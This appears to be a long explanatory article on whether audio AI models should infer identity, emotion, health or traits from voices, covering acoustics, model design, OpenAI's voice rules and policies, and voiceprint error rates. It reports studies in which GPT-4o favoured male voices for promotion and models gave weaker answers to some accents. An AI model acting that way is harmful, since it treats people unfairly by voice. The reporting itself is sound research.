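# Should AI models refuse to infer identity, health or emotion from a voice?

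## What a voice carries and how an AI model hears it

An audio language model is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes sound as input and not only a transcript. People use these models for spoken conversation, phone agents that take bookings, and describing recordings. Because the model receives the voice along with the words, users can ask about the speaker as well as the message, and developers have to decide how the model should respond to such questions.

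Suppose a user plays the model a ten-second voicemail: "Hi, it's me. I'm running late, so start without me and I'll catch up." The user then asks who the speaker is, where they are from, how they feel and whether they are ill.

Questions about a speaker's identity, origin, emotion and health need different kinds of evidence. Naming the speaker requires something to compare the voice with, either a stored voiceprint (a numerical summary of a voice) or recordings of a well-known person in the model's training data. A speaker's origin is a matter of fact, but an accent mostly reflects where and among whom a person learned to speak, so inferring nationality or ethnicity from it is a guess. A judgment about emotion can often be checked only against the speaker's own report or other listeners' opinions. A diagnosis can settle whether the speaker is ill, but it requires an examination.

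### From the lungs to the microphone

Air from the lungs pushes through the larynx and sets two elastic vocal folds vibrating. *Application of nonlinear dynamics theory to understanding normal and pathologic voices* (Švec and Zhang, 2025) describes the pulsing airflow at the folds as the source of the sound and the cavities above as a filter, an account called source-filter theory. The folds' rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The vibration also produces harmonics, tones at whole multiples of that frequency. The throat, mouth and nose make up the vocal tract, which *Deriving Vocal Fold Oscillation Information from Recorded Voice Signals* calls a resonance chamber. It strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the resulting peaks are called formants.

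A crude model gives an idea of how much anatomy gets into the sound. Treat the vocal tract as a plain tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Its lowest resonance lies at

F₁ = c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound and L the length of the tube. An average man's tract measures about 16.9 cm and an average woman's about 14.1 cm. With c at 350 metres per second, the formula gives roughly 520 Hz for the man and 620 Hz for the woman. Speakers shift their formants by moving the tongue and lips, which is what turns one vowel into another, and people from different places shape the same vowel differently. So a single set of peaks depends on the word, the accent and the body at once. That makes it hard to strip the speaker out of a recording and keep the words.

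Prosody is how pitch, loudness and timing change over a phrase, including where the voice rises, which word is stressed and how long the pauses last. Listeners take much of their impression of mood from it. Voice quality is the texture of the sound, such as breathy, rough or hoarse. Švec and Zhang connect heavy roughness with irregular vibration of the vocal folds, and they note that a slight change in tension, symmetry or lung pressure can abruptly shift the folds from one pattern of vibration to another. A disorder can cause such a shift, and a metal singer can produce one deliberately. Hoarseness in the voicemail would therefore be decent evidence of how the vocal folds are moving but rather weak evidence of the cause.

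### The words give people away too

*The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) sorts what speech contains into linguistic information (the words), paralinguistic information (the manner, including mood) and extralinguistic information (lasting facts about the speaker, such as age). The words can be private too, because people say names and phone numbers aloud and their grammar can show signs of a language disorder, as *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) points out. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech, 2025) ranks features of speech by how much each helps to identify a speaker. Linguistic style ranked above the distribution of pitch but below the typical mix of speech sounds, and numerical embeddings built to recognise speakers came top.

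If a caller says "I've got the flu", a model can report the illness without inferring anything from the voice. Experiments on voice inference therefore need to control for what the speaker says. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could name speakers, after excluding every clip whose speaker it could name from the transcript alone. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared guesses about eight traits from audio, guesses from transcripts and random guessing. Guesses from audio did better than chance on most traits, while guesses from transcripts did worse than chance. The transcript scores were probably that low because the models often gave no usable guess from text, so the gap between audio and transcript somewhat overstates what the sound added.

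### Two ways to hand a recording to a language model

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns the voicemail into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a third component reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, the 2024 announcement of its successor, says that the earlier system's language model could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise. From the voicemail, that model would get about fifteen words, with no information about pitch, formants or pause lengths. The transcript preserves word choice and grammar, but also includes the recogniser's mistakes. In one test, the recogniser Whisper wrote "Amante" for "mountie", and the language model then missed a question about Canada.

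In an end-to-end system, the language model works on a representation of the sound itself. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in enough detail to follow the voicemail through it.

1. The recording becomes a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings at 16,000 per second. Ten seconds make 160,000 numbers.
2. Software slides a short window along the list. Each window covers 25 milliseconds (400 readings) and starts 10 milliseconds (160 readings) after the one before, so neighbours overlap. For each window the software measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. Wang and colleagues give the general count as L = ⌊(T − N_w) / N_h⌋ + 1, with T the number of readings, N_w the window size and N_h the step. For the voicemail that comes to 998 windows.
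3. An encoder, a neural network that the Qwen Team trained on 40 million hours of audio with matching text, condenses the windows sixteenfold. It puts out one vector (a long list of numbers) for every 160 milliseconds of sound, or about 62 for the whole message.
4. The system turns the user's written prompt, say "Is this person ill?", into vectors too and joins the two sets into one sequence. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, Z = [φₐ(xₐ) ‖ φₜ(xₜ)], where xₐ is the audio, xₜ the prompt, φ the network that converts each, and ‖ means "followed by".
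5. The language model computes P(yᵢ | Z, y₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the joined sequence and the reply so far. It picks one, adds it and repeats.

Step 5 can produce either a diagnosis or a refusal, as different continuations of the same input. No earlier step removes the information about the speaker, although the form of the audio has some effect on how much is kept. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes continuous vectors like the ones used here, which keep the fine detail of manner and tone, from a limited set of discrete audio tokens, which may lose some of it.

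Both designs are in current use, and so is a mixture of the two. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, lists a chained pipeline, a single speech-to-speech model, and GPT-Live as options. In GPT-Live, a voice model takes in the audio directly. It passes harder work to a second model in the background, according to *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes that second model as a text model. It never receives the audio, so any information it has about the speaker's voice presumably comes from the voice model.

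### Receiving the sound and using it

Access to the sound doesn't guarantee that a model makes anything of it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the "acoustic surplus" of a task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another; A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer. The surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news story but should be large for sarcasm. Billa compared speech models with cascades built on the same underlying language model, and found that on tasks with little surplus, one of the speech models, Ultravox, made nearly the same choices as its cascade, including the errors.

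Billa then examined the internal states of two models. Loudness was easy to read from them right up to the last layer, and pitch was partly readable. Deleting both from Ultravox lowered its accuracy at labelling emotion in clips from the sitcom *Friends* only from 40.8% to 37.7%. The same deletion lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 18 points, but deleting random directions lowered it even more, though Billa erased many more of those. Billa advises caution about the emotion results. The models hardly used the information they held about the voice, which Billa attributes to their training objectives.

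These models were older and mostly small. On other tests, *AzeroS* (2026) reports that end-to-end models did better than cascades where emotion, tone and speaking style matter, but mostly worse on content. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) found its cascade clearly worse only on questions that depended on stress and tone. The advantage of hearing the voice seems to be real but inconsistent, and a developer can't assume that a model is unable to detect a trait just because an earlier model ignored it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, openly downloadable models identified the speaker's gender correctly 92.89% of the time on average.

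### Answering, hedging, refusing and silent use

A model asked whether a caller is ill can respond in three ways. It can say, "Yes, this person has a cold." It can hedge, saying that the voice sounds hoarse, that a cold or a late night would explain it, and that the recording isn't enough to tell. Or it can refuse to judge anyone's health from a voice. A hedged answer still gives information that a worried friend may want and a suspicious employer may misuse. Models also commonly refuse one inference while making others, as when a model declines to name the caller but describes him as "an older man, probably from Glasgow."

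The refusal rate is the share of requests of a given kind that a model declines. Refusals count as misses in accuracy scores, so the two figures need to be read together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio gave the right gender for only 4.26% of clips, far worse than chance, but it had refused 63.44% of the time. About a third of the replies were neither right nor counted as refusals, and the two figures don't show whether those replies were wrong or vague.

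A model can also use a trait without mentioning it, even when nobody has asked about the speaker. This silent use can be welcome, as when a model replies more gently to someone who sounds upset, but it can also look like discrimination. In a study by He and colleagues, 43 synthetic voices spoke the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and GPT-4o was asked whether to promote each speaker. It recommended promoting 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%). The samples were small, and some variants of the test showed less bias or none. A cascade would have passed the language model only a transcript, so if every transcript was correct, the voice could not have affected the recommendation.

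In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) show why asking a model about a trait is a poor test of whether it uses that trait without saying so. They cloned voices with six English accents, used them to ask three speech models identical questions, and also asked the models to name the accent. The models were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for blind guessing. Yet human raters, who saw only the written replies, found those given to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those given to US English. Although the replies stayed polite, the weak ones tended to be short and generic. The study used two voices per accent, so the quirks of a single voice or of the cloning software could explain part of the gap, and scores from an automatic judge showed no significant overall effect of accent. *From Seeing it to Experiencing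 it* (2026) found that 15% to 33% of replies were low quality, depending on accent and gender, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Such effects may originate in the speech encoder, before the language model. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) attributes a consistent male-oriented bias in one family of speech models to their shared Whisper encoder, because the underlying language models were biased in different directions when given text. This is an argument by elimination, but if it is correct, training the language model to decline questions about gender would not remove the bias from the encoder.

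### Measuring a guess

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing alone. The accent test used equal numbers of six accents, so a model that labeled every recording "US English" would be right one time in six. The models nearly did this, giving that label to 171 of 180 recordings. If nine in ten speakers had been American, labeling every recording "US English" would have scored 90%.

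Further measures matter for a yes-or-no trait. Suppose a model is tested on the voices of 1,000 people, 20 of whom have an invented condition, Q. The base rate, the share of people who have the condition, is 2%. The model flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity (the share of people with Q that it flags) is 90%. It does not flag 882 of the 980 others, so its specificity (the share of people without Q that it does not flag) is also 90%.

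| | Have Q | Don't have Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. More than five in six flagged people do not have the condition, although the model classifies about 90% of all speakers correctly. A model that never flagged anyone would classify about 98% correctly.

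In general, with base rate p,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For the same model in a clinic where 30% of visitors have Q, the value rises to about 79%. A given voice sounds the same in both places and the model's skill doesn't change, but it is fair to conclude that a flagged person probably has Q only in the clinic, not among the general public. The model can't tell from the voicemail alone which group the caller belongs to.

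## What AI companies tell their voice models to refuse

A voice model rarely knows who made a recording or why a user is asking about it, so its developer has to decide in advance which questions it should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains an early and detailed set of rules for this. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and of what the developer did about them. GPT-4o was the end-to-end model that then ran ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and OpenAI trained it to respond in four ways:

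- Refuse to name a speaker from the sound of the voice.
- Name the speaker if the words give the identity away, or if they are a famous quotation.
- Refuse to guess at traits that the audio can't settle, such as intelligence.
- Answer questions about traits that the audio might settle, such as accent, but hedge the answer.

OpenAI did this in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model replies. These are OpenAI's rules, and models from Google or Alibaba may behave differently.

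### Naming the speaker

OpenAI cited privacy and surveillance as its reasons for the rule on names. It was worried mainly about private individuals, but also about public figures in obscure recordings, where a politician might not expect to be recognized.

The model may still use what the speaker says. The voicemail from the previous section opens with "Hi, it's me", which doesn't identify the caller, so GPT-4o should decline to name them. If it opened with "Hi, it's Dana from the clinic", the model could give that name.

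The exception for quotations is odder. In OpenAI's example, a random person says "four score and seven years ago", the opening of the Gettysburg Address, and the model should identify the speaker as Abraham Lincoln. If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, the model should refuse to identify the speaker. Taken literally, the Lincoln answer is wrong, because he died twelve years before Edison invented the phonograph. But a user who plays that line and asks who it is most likely wants to know whose words they are, and refusing would withhold a fact found in school textbooks. A more careful reply would credit the words to Lincoln without saying who is reading them.

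Both exceptions apply when someone could answer from a transcript alone. In those cases the answer doesn't depend on the voice, so refusing protects nobody.

The test is harder to apply when a public figure speaks their own best-known line. The model may attribute the quotation, which also names the person on the recording. If an impressionist delivers the same line, the model should give the same answer, even though someone else is speaking. A user can't tell from the reply alone whether the model went by the words or recognised the speaker.

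OpenAI has also sold a form of voice matching. Its transcription guide describes gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, a model that labels each part of a recording by speaker. A developer can supply up to four named reference clips, each two to ten seconds long, and the model matches passages to those names. OpenAI now advises against using the model for ordinary transcription and will shut it down on February 26, 2027.

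The tool can't identify a stranger, because it matches voices to people the developer has already named. That makes it useful for meeting minutes. With a few seconds of an employee's speech, it could also help a manager check whether that employee left an anonymous complaint. So OpenAI's refusal rule covers a model in conversation, but the company doesn't prohibit all voice recognition.

### Why race is refused and accent is not

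OpenAI uses the term ungrounded inference for a guess about something that "could not be determined solely from audio content". Its examples are:

- race
- religious beliefs and political attributes
- socioeconomic status or occupation
- intelligence and personality traits
- appearance, such as attractiveness or eye colour
- gender identity and sexual preference
- criminal history

The GPT-4o System Card defines "sensitive trait attribution" as inferring something about a speaker that "could plausibly be determined solely from audio content", such as accent or nationality. If asked about an accent, the model should say something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

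Accent fits its definition well because it is a property of the sound, but nationality fits poorly. A woman who grew up in Leeds on a Pakistani passport will probably sound as if she comes from Leeds, and a recording of her voice can't reveal her passport. Strictly, her nationality "could not be determined" from the audio, which would put it in the same category as race. The word "plausibly" makes the test less strict, presumably because accent and nationality often go together. But accent also goes with race in some places and with class in many. The line between the two categories therefore seems to depend partly on what a recording can reveal and partly on how much offence or damage a wrong guess would do, although OpenAI states only the first criterion.

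"Could not be determined" also seems too strong for a speaker's gender, since Wang and colleagues found that open models usually get it right. The phrase does fit gender identity, which is what OpenAI lists, because a voice can't establish a person's own sense of their gender. The card doesn't address the simpler question of whether a voice sounds male or female. GPT-4o-Audio often declined that question too, so it may have treated the two as the same.

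OpenAI also expects different harms from the two kinds of guess. For ungrounded inference, it cites allocative harm, such as someone losing out on a job or a loan, and representational harm, where a group is demeaned or stereotyped. For sensitive traits, it cites surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. A hedge helps with a mistaken guess because it warns the user not to rely on it, but it does very little to prevent surveillance. Someone sorting ten thousand recordings by accent can ignore the words "based on the audio" and keep the label, which becomes more useful as the model gets better at identifying accents. They can also use the accent to guess the speaker's race without the model's help.

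### Emotion and illness are on neither list

OpenAI's 2024 rules don't explicitly cover two of the four questions about the voicemail, how the caller feels and whether the caller is ill. OpenAI introduced both lists with the words "things such as", so either definition can still cover a trait that isn't listed. The company included emotional perception among the topics it gave its red teamers (outside testers who try to provoke bad behaviour), but it didn't publish a rule about emotion.

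The definitions apply fairly naturally to mood. A listener can plausibly take a trembling or flat voice as a sign of distress, so the model should say how the person sounds and hedge. Illness is harder because hoarseness is audible but its cause isn't. This suggests that the model should describe the hoarseness and decline to diagnose, though someone could argue that a heavy cold is easier to hear than a nationality and deserves the same hedged answer. A model trained on examples of refusing to rate intelligence and agreeing to name accents has to generalize to mood and illness, and may not do so the same way each time.

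The definitions also refer only to "a speaker", without distinguishing the user's own voice from anyone else's. The same rule therefore applies to a person rehearsing for an interview who asks "Do I come across as intelligent?" and to an employer asking about a candidate. The privacy argument for refusing doesn't apply to the first request, because it exposes only the person making it. There is still a reason to refuse both requests, since the model has no sound basis for answering either.

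### What became of the 2024 rules

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but did not change developers' access at that time. The rules matter now only to the extent that OpenAI carried them over to later models, which its public documents leave rather unclear.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, has a privacy section that tells the model not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is somewhere online. Whether something counts as private depends partly on context. For instance, the model should give out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one. The section has root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it.

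The privacy rule mentions neither voices nor speakers' traits. Its worked examples all concern looking up or compiling facts that already exist: a phone number, a list of estate agents, the home addresses of a firm's employees. An inference from a voice differs because it may produce a claim that nobody had recorded and that may be false. One could read the rule as covering information about a stranger's illness however the model obtained it, or as covering only information that the model retrieves.

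However, another section of the Model Spec lets the model transform or analyse material that the user has supplied, even if it is sensitive, as long as the model adds nothing sensitive of its own. OpenAI's example is converting an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. By that logic, a model may summarise a voicemail in which the caller mentions having the flu. Inferring the flu from the caller's congested voice looks more like adding sensitive information, even though the congestion is also in the recording.

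The version quoted here dates from October 2025. OpenAI released the latest update on August 18, 2026. Its listed changes concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. None is about privacy or voice, but the list also includes unspecified small changes.

OpenAI may still apply its voice rules even though the current Model Spec doesn't include them. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec doesn't record every internal policy distinction, so the company's training material could well contain more detailed instructions about speakers. The same article describes the Spec as a way for outsiders to tell a bug from a feature, but the Spec can't serve that purpose here, because someone whose voice model refuses to describe an accent has no current public rule to check the refusal against.

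OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published on July 8, shows that the company still tests its voice models for speaker identification and "sensitive train identification", evidently a misprint for "trait". It covers GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, which OpenAI made the default voice models for paying and free ChatGPT users respectively. Red teamers tested the models without the surrounding filters, starting before any safety training and returning for two more rounds as the safeguards improved. OpenAI used the early findings to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, and found that the models already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. It doesn't say which group speaker identification fell into. Its account of the red teaming also doesn't restate the 2024 definitions or give a score for either topic.

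OpenAI notes that when GPT-Live hands work to another model, the result reflects that other model's safety training. This probably doesn't help much with questions about a voice. The second model gets text, so it could refuse a question such as "Is she ill?", but it couldn't tell whether the voice model had already added a guess about her health to the text. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1.

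### What customers have to promise

OpenAI trains a model to follow the rules written for it, though the model may not always refuse when it should. A rule for customers is a contract term. The model may still answer, but the customer can break the agreement by asking the question or by using the answer in a prohibited way.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain several terms that apply to voices. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings", unless necessary for medical or safety reasons. They also may not classify people by personal traits or biometric data, which OpenAI says includes inferring sensitive attributes. The policies also ban real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and predicting solely from someone's traits or a profile that they will commit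 a crime.

The terms don't mention illness by name, but a health app could still violate the ban on inferring sensitive attributes, or a separate term that forbids offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also need human review before they automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, insurance and medicine.

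Some of this wording follows European law. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists banned uses for customers, including an emotion clause almost the same as the one in OpenAI's general policies. Customers outside Europe, such as those in Texas, also accept the clause because it is in the general policies.

| Inference from a voice | What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do (2024) | What OpenAI's customers may not do (November 2026) |
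|---|---|---|
| Speaker's name, from the sound | Refuse | Identify people remotely in real time in public spaces; profile or monitor people's private information without authorisation |
| Speaker's name, from the words or a famous quotation | Answer | No specific term |
| Race, religion, politics, sexual preference | Refuse | Infer sensitive attributes from biometric data |
| Accent, nationality | Answer with a hedge | Unclear, because the policies don't define "sensitive attributes" |
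| Intelligence, personality | Refuse | Classify people by personal traits |
| Criminal history | Refuse | Predict crime solely from traits or profiling |
| Emotion | No published rule | Infer it at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Illness | No published rule | No term that names it; the terms on sensitive attributes and licensed advice may apply |

The row on accent may contain a contradiction. In 2024, OpenAI classed accent and nationality as sensitive traits and trained GPT-4o to answer questions about them. If a voice recording is biometric data and nationality is a sensitive attribute, the current terms forbid customers to seek an answer that GPT-4o was trained to give. There would be no conflict if the ban is aimed at businesses that sort people and not at a user curious about one voice. It is unclear from the text which reading is right.

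A contract term makes some sense for emotion because the objection is to the setting in which it is inferred. Suppose one person plays a friend's voicemail and asks whether the speaker sounds stressed, and a manager plays a recording of an employee and asks the same thing. OpenAI's terms permit the first question and generally forbid the second, but the model may receive the same words and much the same kind of audio in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that some misuse depends on what happens to an answer after the model gives it, so the company deals with such misuse mainly outside the model. When a developer builds an app on an OpenAI model, the model can't reliably detect whether there is a separate end user.

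It is also unclear whether the emotion term covers a model that responds to a person's emotion without stating it. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) advertises that GPT-Realtime-2 can speak "empathetically when a user is frustrated". To do that, the model has to pick up frustration from the words, the voice or both. On a company's internal IT helpdesk, it would respond to an employee's emotions at work without stating a judgment about them. The clause refers to "inference", which could cover this, though it seems unlikely that OpenAI means to ban a sympathetic tone.

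An advantage of contract terms is that OpenAI can adjust them to the customer. It may grant a partner an exception for a particular use after looking at the safeguards, and any use of its services for law enforcement needs its review and approval first. A trained refusal stops a hospital as well as a stalker unless OpenAI builds in an exception. But it takes effect as soon as someone makes the request, whereas a contract term works only if the customer obeys it or OpenAI notices the breach and cuts off access.

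The person whose voice is recorded usually isn't a party to the contract. OpenAI reports that Yelp, the reviews company, uses GPT-Live-1 in a service that answers calls about reservations and food orders. Someone who calls to order a pizza hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms and may never have heard of them. If the business tried to log which callers sounded drunk, foreign or ill, the callers wouldn't know, and they wouldn't learn whether the model had refused or the business had broken its contract.

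## Identifying a speaker

OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to name a speaker from the sound of the voice, unless the words are a famous quotation. Software can identify a speaker in two ways: a system can compare a recording with stored voiceprints, or a model can recognise a voice from its training data. Engineers have measured the errors of voiceprint matching for decades, but there is much less evidence on how often a model relying on its training names the wrong person.

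### How voiceprint matching works

Suppose a woman called Dana sets up voice login at her bank. Later, someone phones and claims to be her.

1. Dana speaks for a few seconds, and the bank stores her voiceprint under her name. This step is enrolment.
2. When the call comes in, an encoder turns the caller's speech into a voiceprint too. The encoder in *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) produces a vector of 192 numbers for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound. Averaging those vectors gives one vector for the whole clip. In training, the network sees clips from thousands of speakers and learns to place clips of the same person close together.
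3. The system computes a similarity score for the two voiceprints.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the caller as Dana.

The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Loosely, it compares the pattern of the numbers and ignores their overall size. In an invented example with three-number voiceprints, Dana's is (2, 1, 2). A caller with (2, 2, 1) scores 8/9, or about 0.89, and a caller with (−1, 2, 2) scores 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first caller and reject the second.

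The system can go wrong by accepting a stranger as Dana (a false match) or by turning Dana away (a false rejection). A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. To compare systems with a single number, researchers report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. A bank would probably set a higher threshold than this, because it would rather turn Dana away than let a thief into her account.

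Error rates are low on good recordings. The standard test is VoxCeleb1, which *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as over 100,000 clips of 1,251 celebrities, mostly from YouTube interviews. Yin and colleagues report an equal error rate of 0.67% on the test's original list of pairs and 1.63% on a harder list, where both voices in each pair have the same gender. An older competing system did slightly better on both, at 0.57% and 1.46%.

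### What makes matching worse

Speaker recognition is much less accurate on short clips. When Yin and colleagues cut the recordings to two seconds, their system's equal error rate on the original list rose to 1.73%. It was 3.84% at one second, about the time it takes to say "Hi, it's me," and 9.12% at half a second.

Recording conditions also affect accuracy. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) built sets of difficult pairs of clips, half of them from the same speaker, so that guessing would score 50%. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used matching system, scored 94.1% on the set where same-speaker clips were recorded more than ten years apart. It scored 88.3% on the set testing distance to the microphone, 80.1% when the clips came from different scenes, and 78.8% on clips under two seconds.

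Compression removes detail that the encoder needs. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) reports that ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate rose from 0.86% to 10.29% when audio was compressed to 1.5 kilobits per second. That is extreme compression, but ordinary phone calls also lose detail. According to *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (2025), most research uses clips from online video, sampled 16,000 times a second, and rather neglects telephone speech, which uses various codecs and half that sampling rate. An error rate below 1% on YouTube interviews is therefore a poor predictor of how well a system would do on a voicemail.

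None of these tests covered illness. A cold or laryngitis changes how the vocal folds vibrate and how the nose and throat resonate, so it presumably makes a person sound less like their enrolment recording. This would usually cause a false rejection, because there is no reason a hoarse Dana should sound more like another particular customer.

Cloned voices cause the opposite error. A good clone closely resembles the target's voice and so gets a high similarity score, which leaves a system that only compares voiceprints with little defence. Many systems add a detector for synthetic speech, but detectors also struggle with bad audio. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) tested a range of detectors on Russian speech. Even the best detector for each type of compression had an equal error rate between 13% and 24%, and with added background noise the best rate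 was about 29%.

### From one claimed name to ten thousand

Voice login is speaker verification. The caller claims to be Dana, and the system compares the caller's voice only with Dana's. If the system's false-match rate is 1%, a thief claiming to be Dana has a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing. A bank that also asks for a password might accept that risk.

Suppose an investigator compares an anonymous voicemail with 10,000 stored voiceprints, using the same software and threshold. About 1% of the wrong people will pass, which gives the investigator roughly 100 false names. If the caller isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Otherwise the list will probably include the right name as well, but only the scores will distinguish it from the others.

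If a database contains N people other than the speaker and the false-match rate is f, a search will return f × N false names on average. The chance of at least one false name is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ if the errors are independent.

| False-match rate | Expected false names among 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |

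To make naming the wrong person unlikely, the investigator needs a false-match rate about a thousand times lower than the bank accepted. Raising the threshold can do this, but the system will then miss the right person more often, particularly on a short or noisy recording.

Showing only the best-scoring name doesn't make that name reliable, since someone always scores highest. Errors also aren't independent. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) warns that a model with a low equal error rate on balanced pairs may still perform badly when searching a large collection, partly because of "hubness", where a few voiceprints are close to many others. Someone with such a voiceprint could turn up in many searches.

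### Naming a voice without a database

An audio language model can name a famous person without an enrolment step. Its training data may include interviews, speeches and videos that pair a voice with a name, perhaps in a title, a caption or a host's introduction. Training adjusts the model to predict likely text from what came before, so after enough clips of one politician, that politician's name becomes a likely continuation of the sound. A Princeton team, He and colleagues, thinks this is probably how GPT-4o came to recognise voices, although the team couldn't inspect its training data. A bank can delete Dana's voiceprint from a list, but in a model like this, whatever corresponds to a voiceprint is spread over the network's internal numbers, so it can't be deleted the same way. Whether the law counts it as a voiceprint is a separate question.

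In *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the same team tested whether GPT-4o could identify people by voice. They collected 150 clips for each of 12 public figures from YouTube videos that premiered after the summer of 2024. GPT-4o's training data had ended by then, so the model couldn't have memorised the recordings. They removed the clips whose speaker could be identified from the transcript alone, played GPT-4o the rest, asked who was speaking and took the majority answer over five attempts.

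GPT-4o named Donald Trump correctly in 100% of the clips it answered, Kamala Harris in 72.1% and Barack Obama in 64.4%. The poet Ocean Vuong had the lowest rate, 11.5%, which is still far above chance because the model could have given any name. Fame doesn't explain the order very well. Jimmy Donaldson (MrBeast), who has one of the largest audiences on YouTube, scored 31.8%, compared with 70.1% for Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics.

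Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on all twelve people, with 50% for Trump and 4.1% for Vuong. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, scored zero on eight of them. The researchers filtered the clips separately for each model, so the recordings differed slightly between models.

These accuracy figures leave out refusals. GPT-4o declined to identify the speaker in 16.1% of the Trump clips, so it named him in about 84% of all the clips that passed the filter. The filter also can't remove every clue other than the voice. A clip may contain a studio's acoustics or a familiar interviewer, and wording that doesn't identify the speaker in a transcript might be enough when the model also hears it spoken. Still, 100% accuracy on the clips it answered would be hard to explain unless the model relied mainly on the voice.

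The experiment provides much less evidence about private people. He and colleagues argue that the capability extends beyond public figures, but all twelve of their speakers had plenty of audio online under their own names. A model can't recall who someone is if its training data never paired their voice with their name. Very many people fall in between, with a few podcast episodes, a recorded council meeting or a small video channel, and the experiment doesn't show how much audio is enough for a model to identify them.

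The 100% is also only a sensitivity, the share of Trump's clips that GPT-4o attributed to him. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would give Trump's name to an impressionist, or a comedian's name to an unknown speaker. For a private person, being mistaken for someone else may be the more realistic risk. Measuring it would require a test with unknown speakers, for whom "I don't know" is the right answer.

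A user could try to identify a speaker by playing the model two recordings, one of them labelled, and asking whether the voices match. General audio models have been poor at this. Thebaud and colleagues asked several of them to compare pairs of VoxCeleb1 clips and rate their confidence. GPT-4o's audio model had an equal error rate of 22.6% and Gemini 3 Flash had one of 45.1%, where guessing would give 50%. ECAPA-TDNN, which was built to compare voices, had a rate of 0.89%. On a harder list of pairs, where gender could not help tell the speakers apart, GPT-4o's rate rose to 38.9%, which suggests that it had been relying largely on broad features of the voice. The scoring may explain some of the error, because no model used more than 16 different confidence values.

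This weakness is easy to fix. Thebaud and colleagues fed ECAPA-TDNN's voiceprints into a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained only a connecting layer and a small set of added weights to produce yes-or-no answers, which reduced the error rate to 1.87%. Ren and colleagues trained an existing audio model, Kimi-Audio, on labelled pairs. Its accuracy on clips under two seconds rose from 53.7% to 80.9%, slightly above ECAPA-TDNN's. So a model's failure to match strangers' voices does not give those strangers lasting protection.

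### Prison calls, bank logins and meetings

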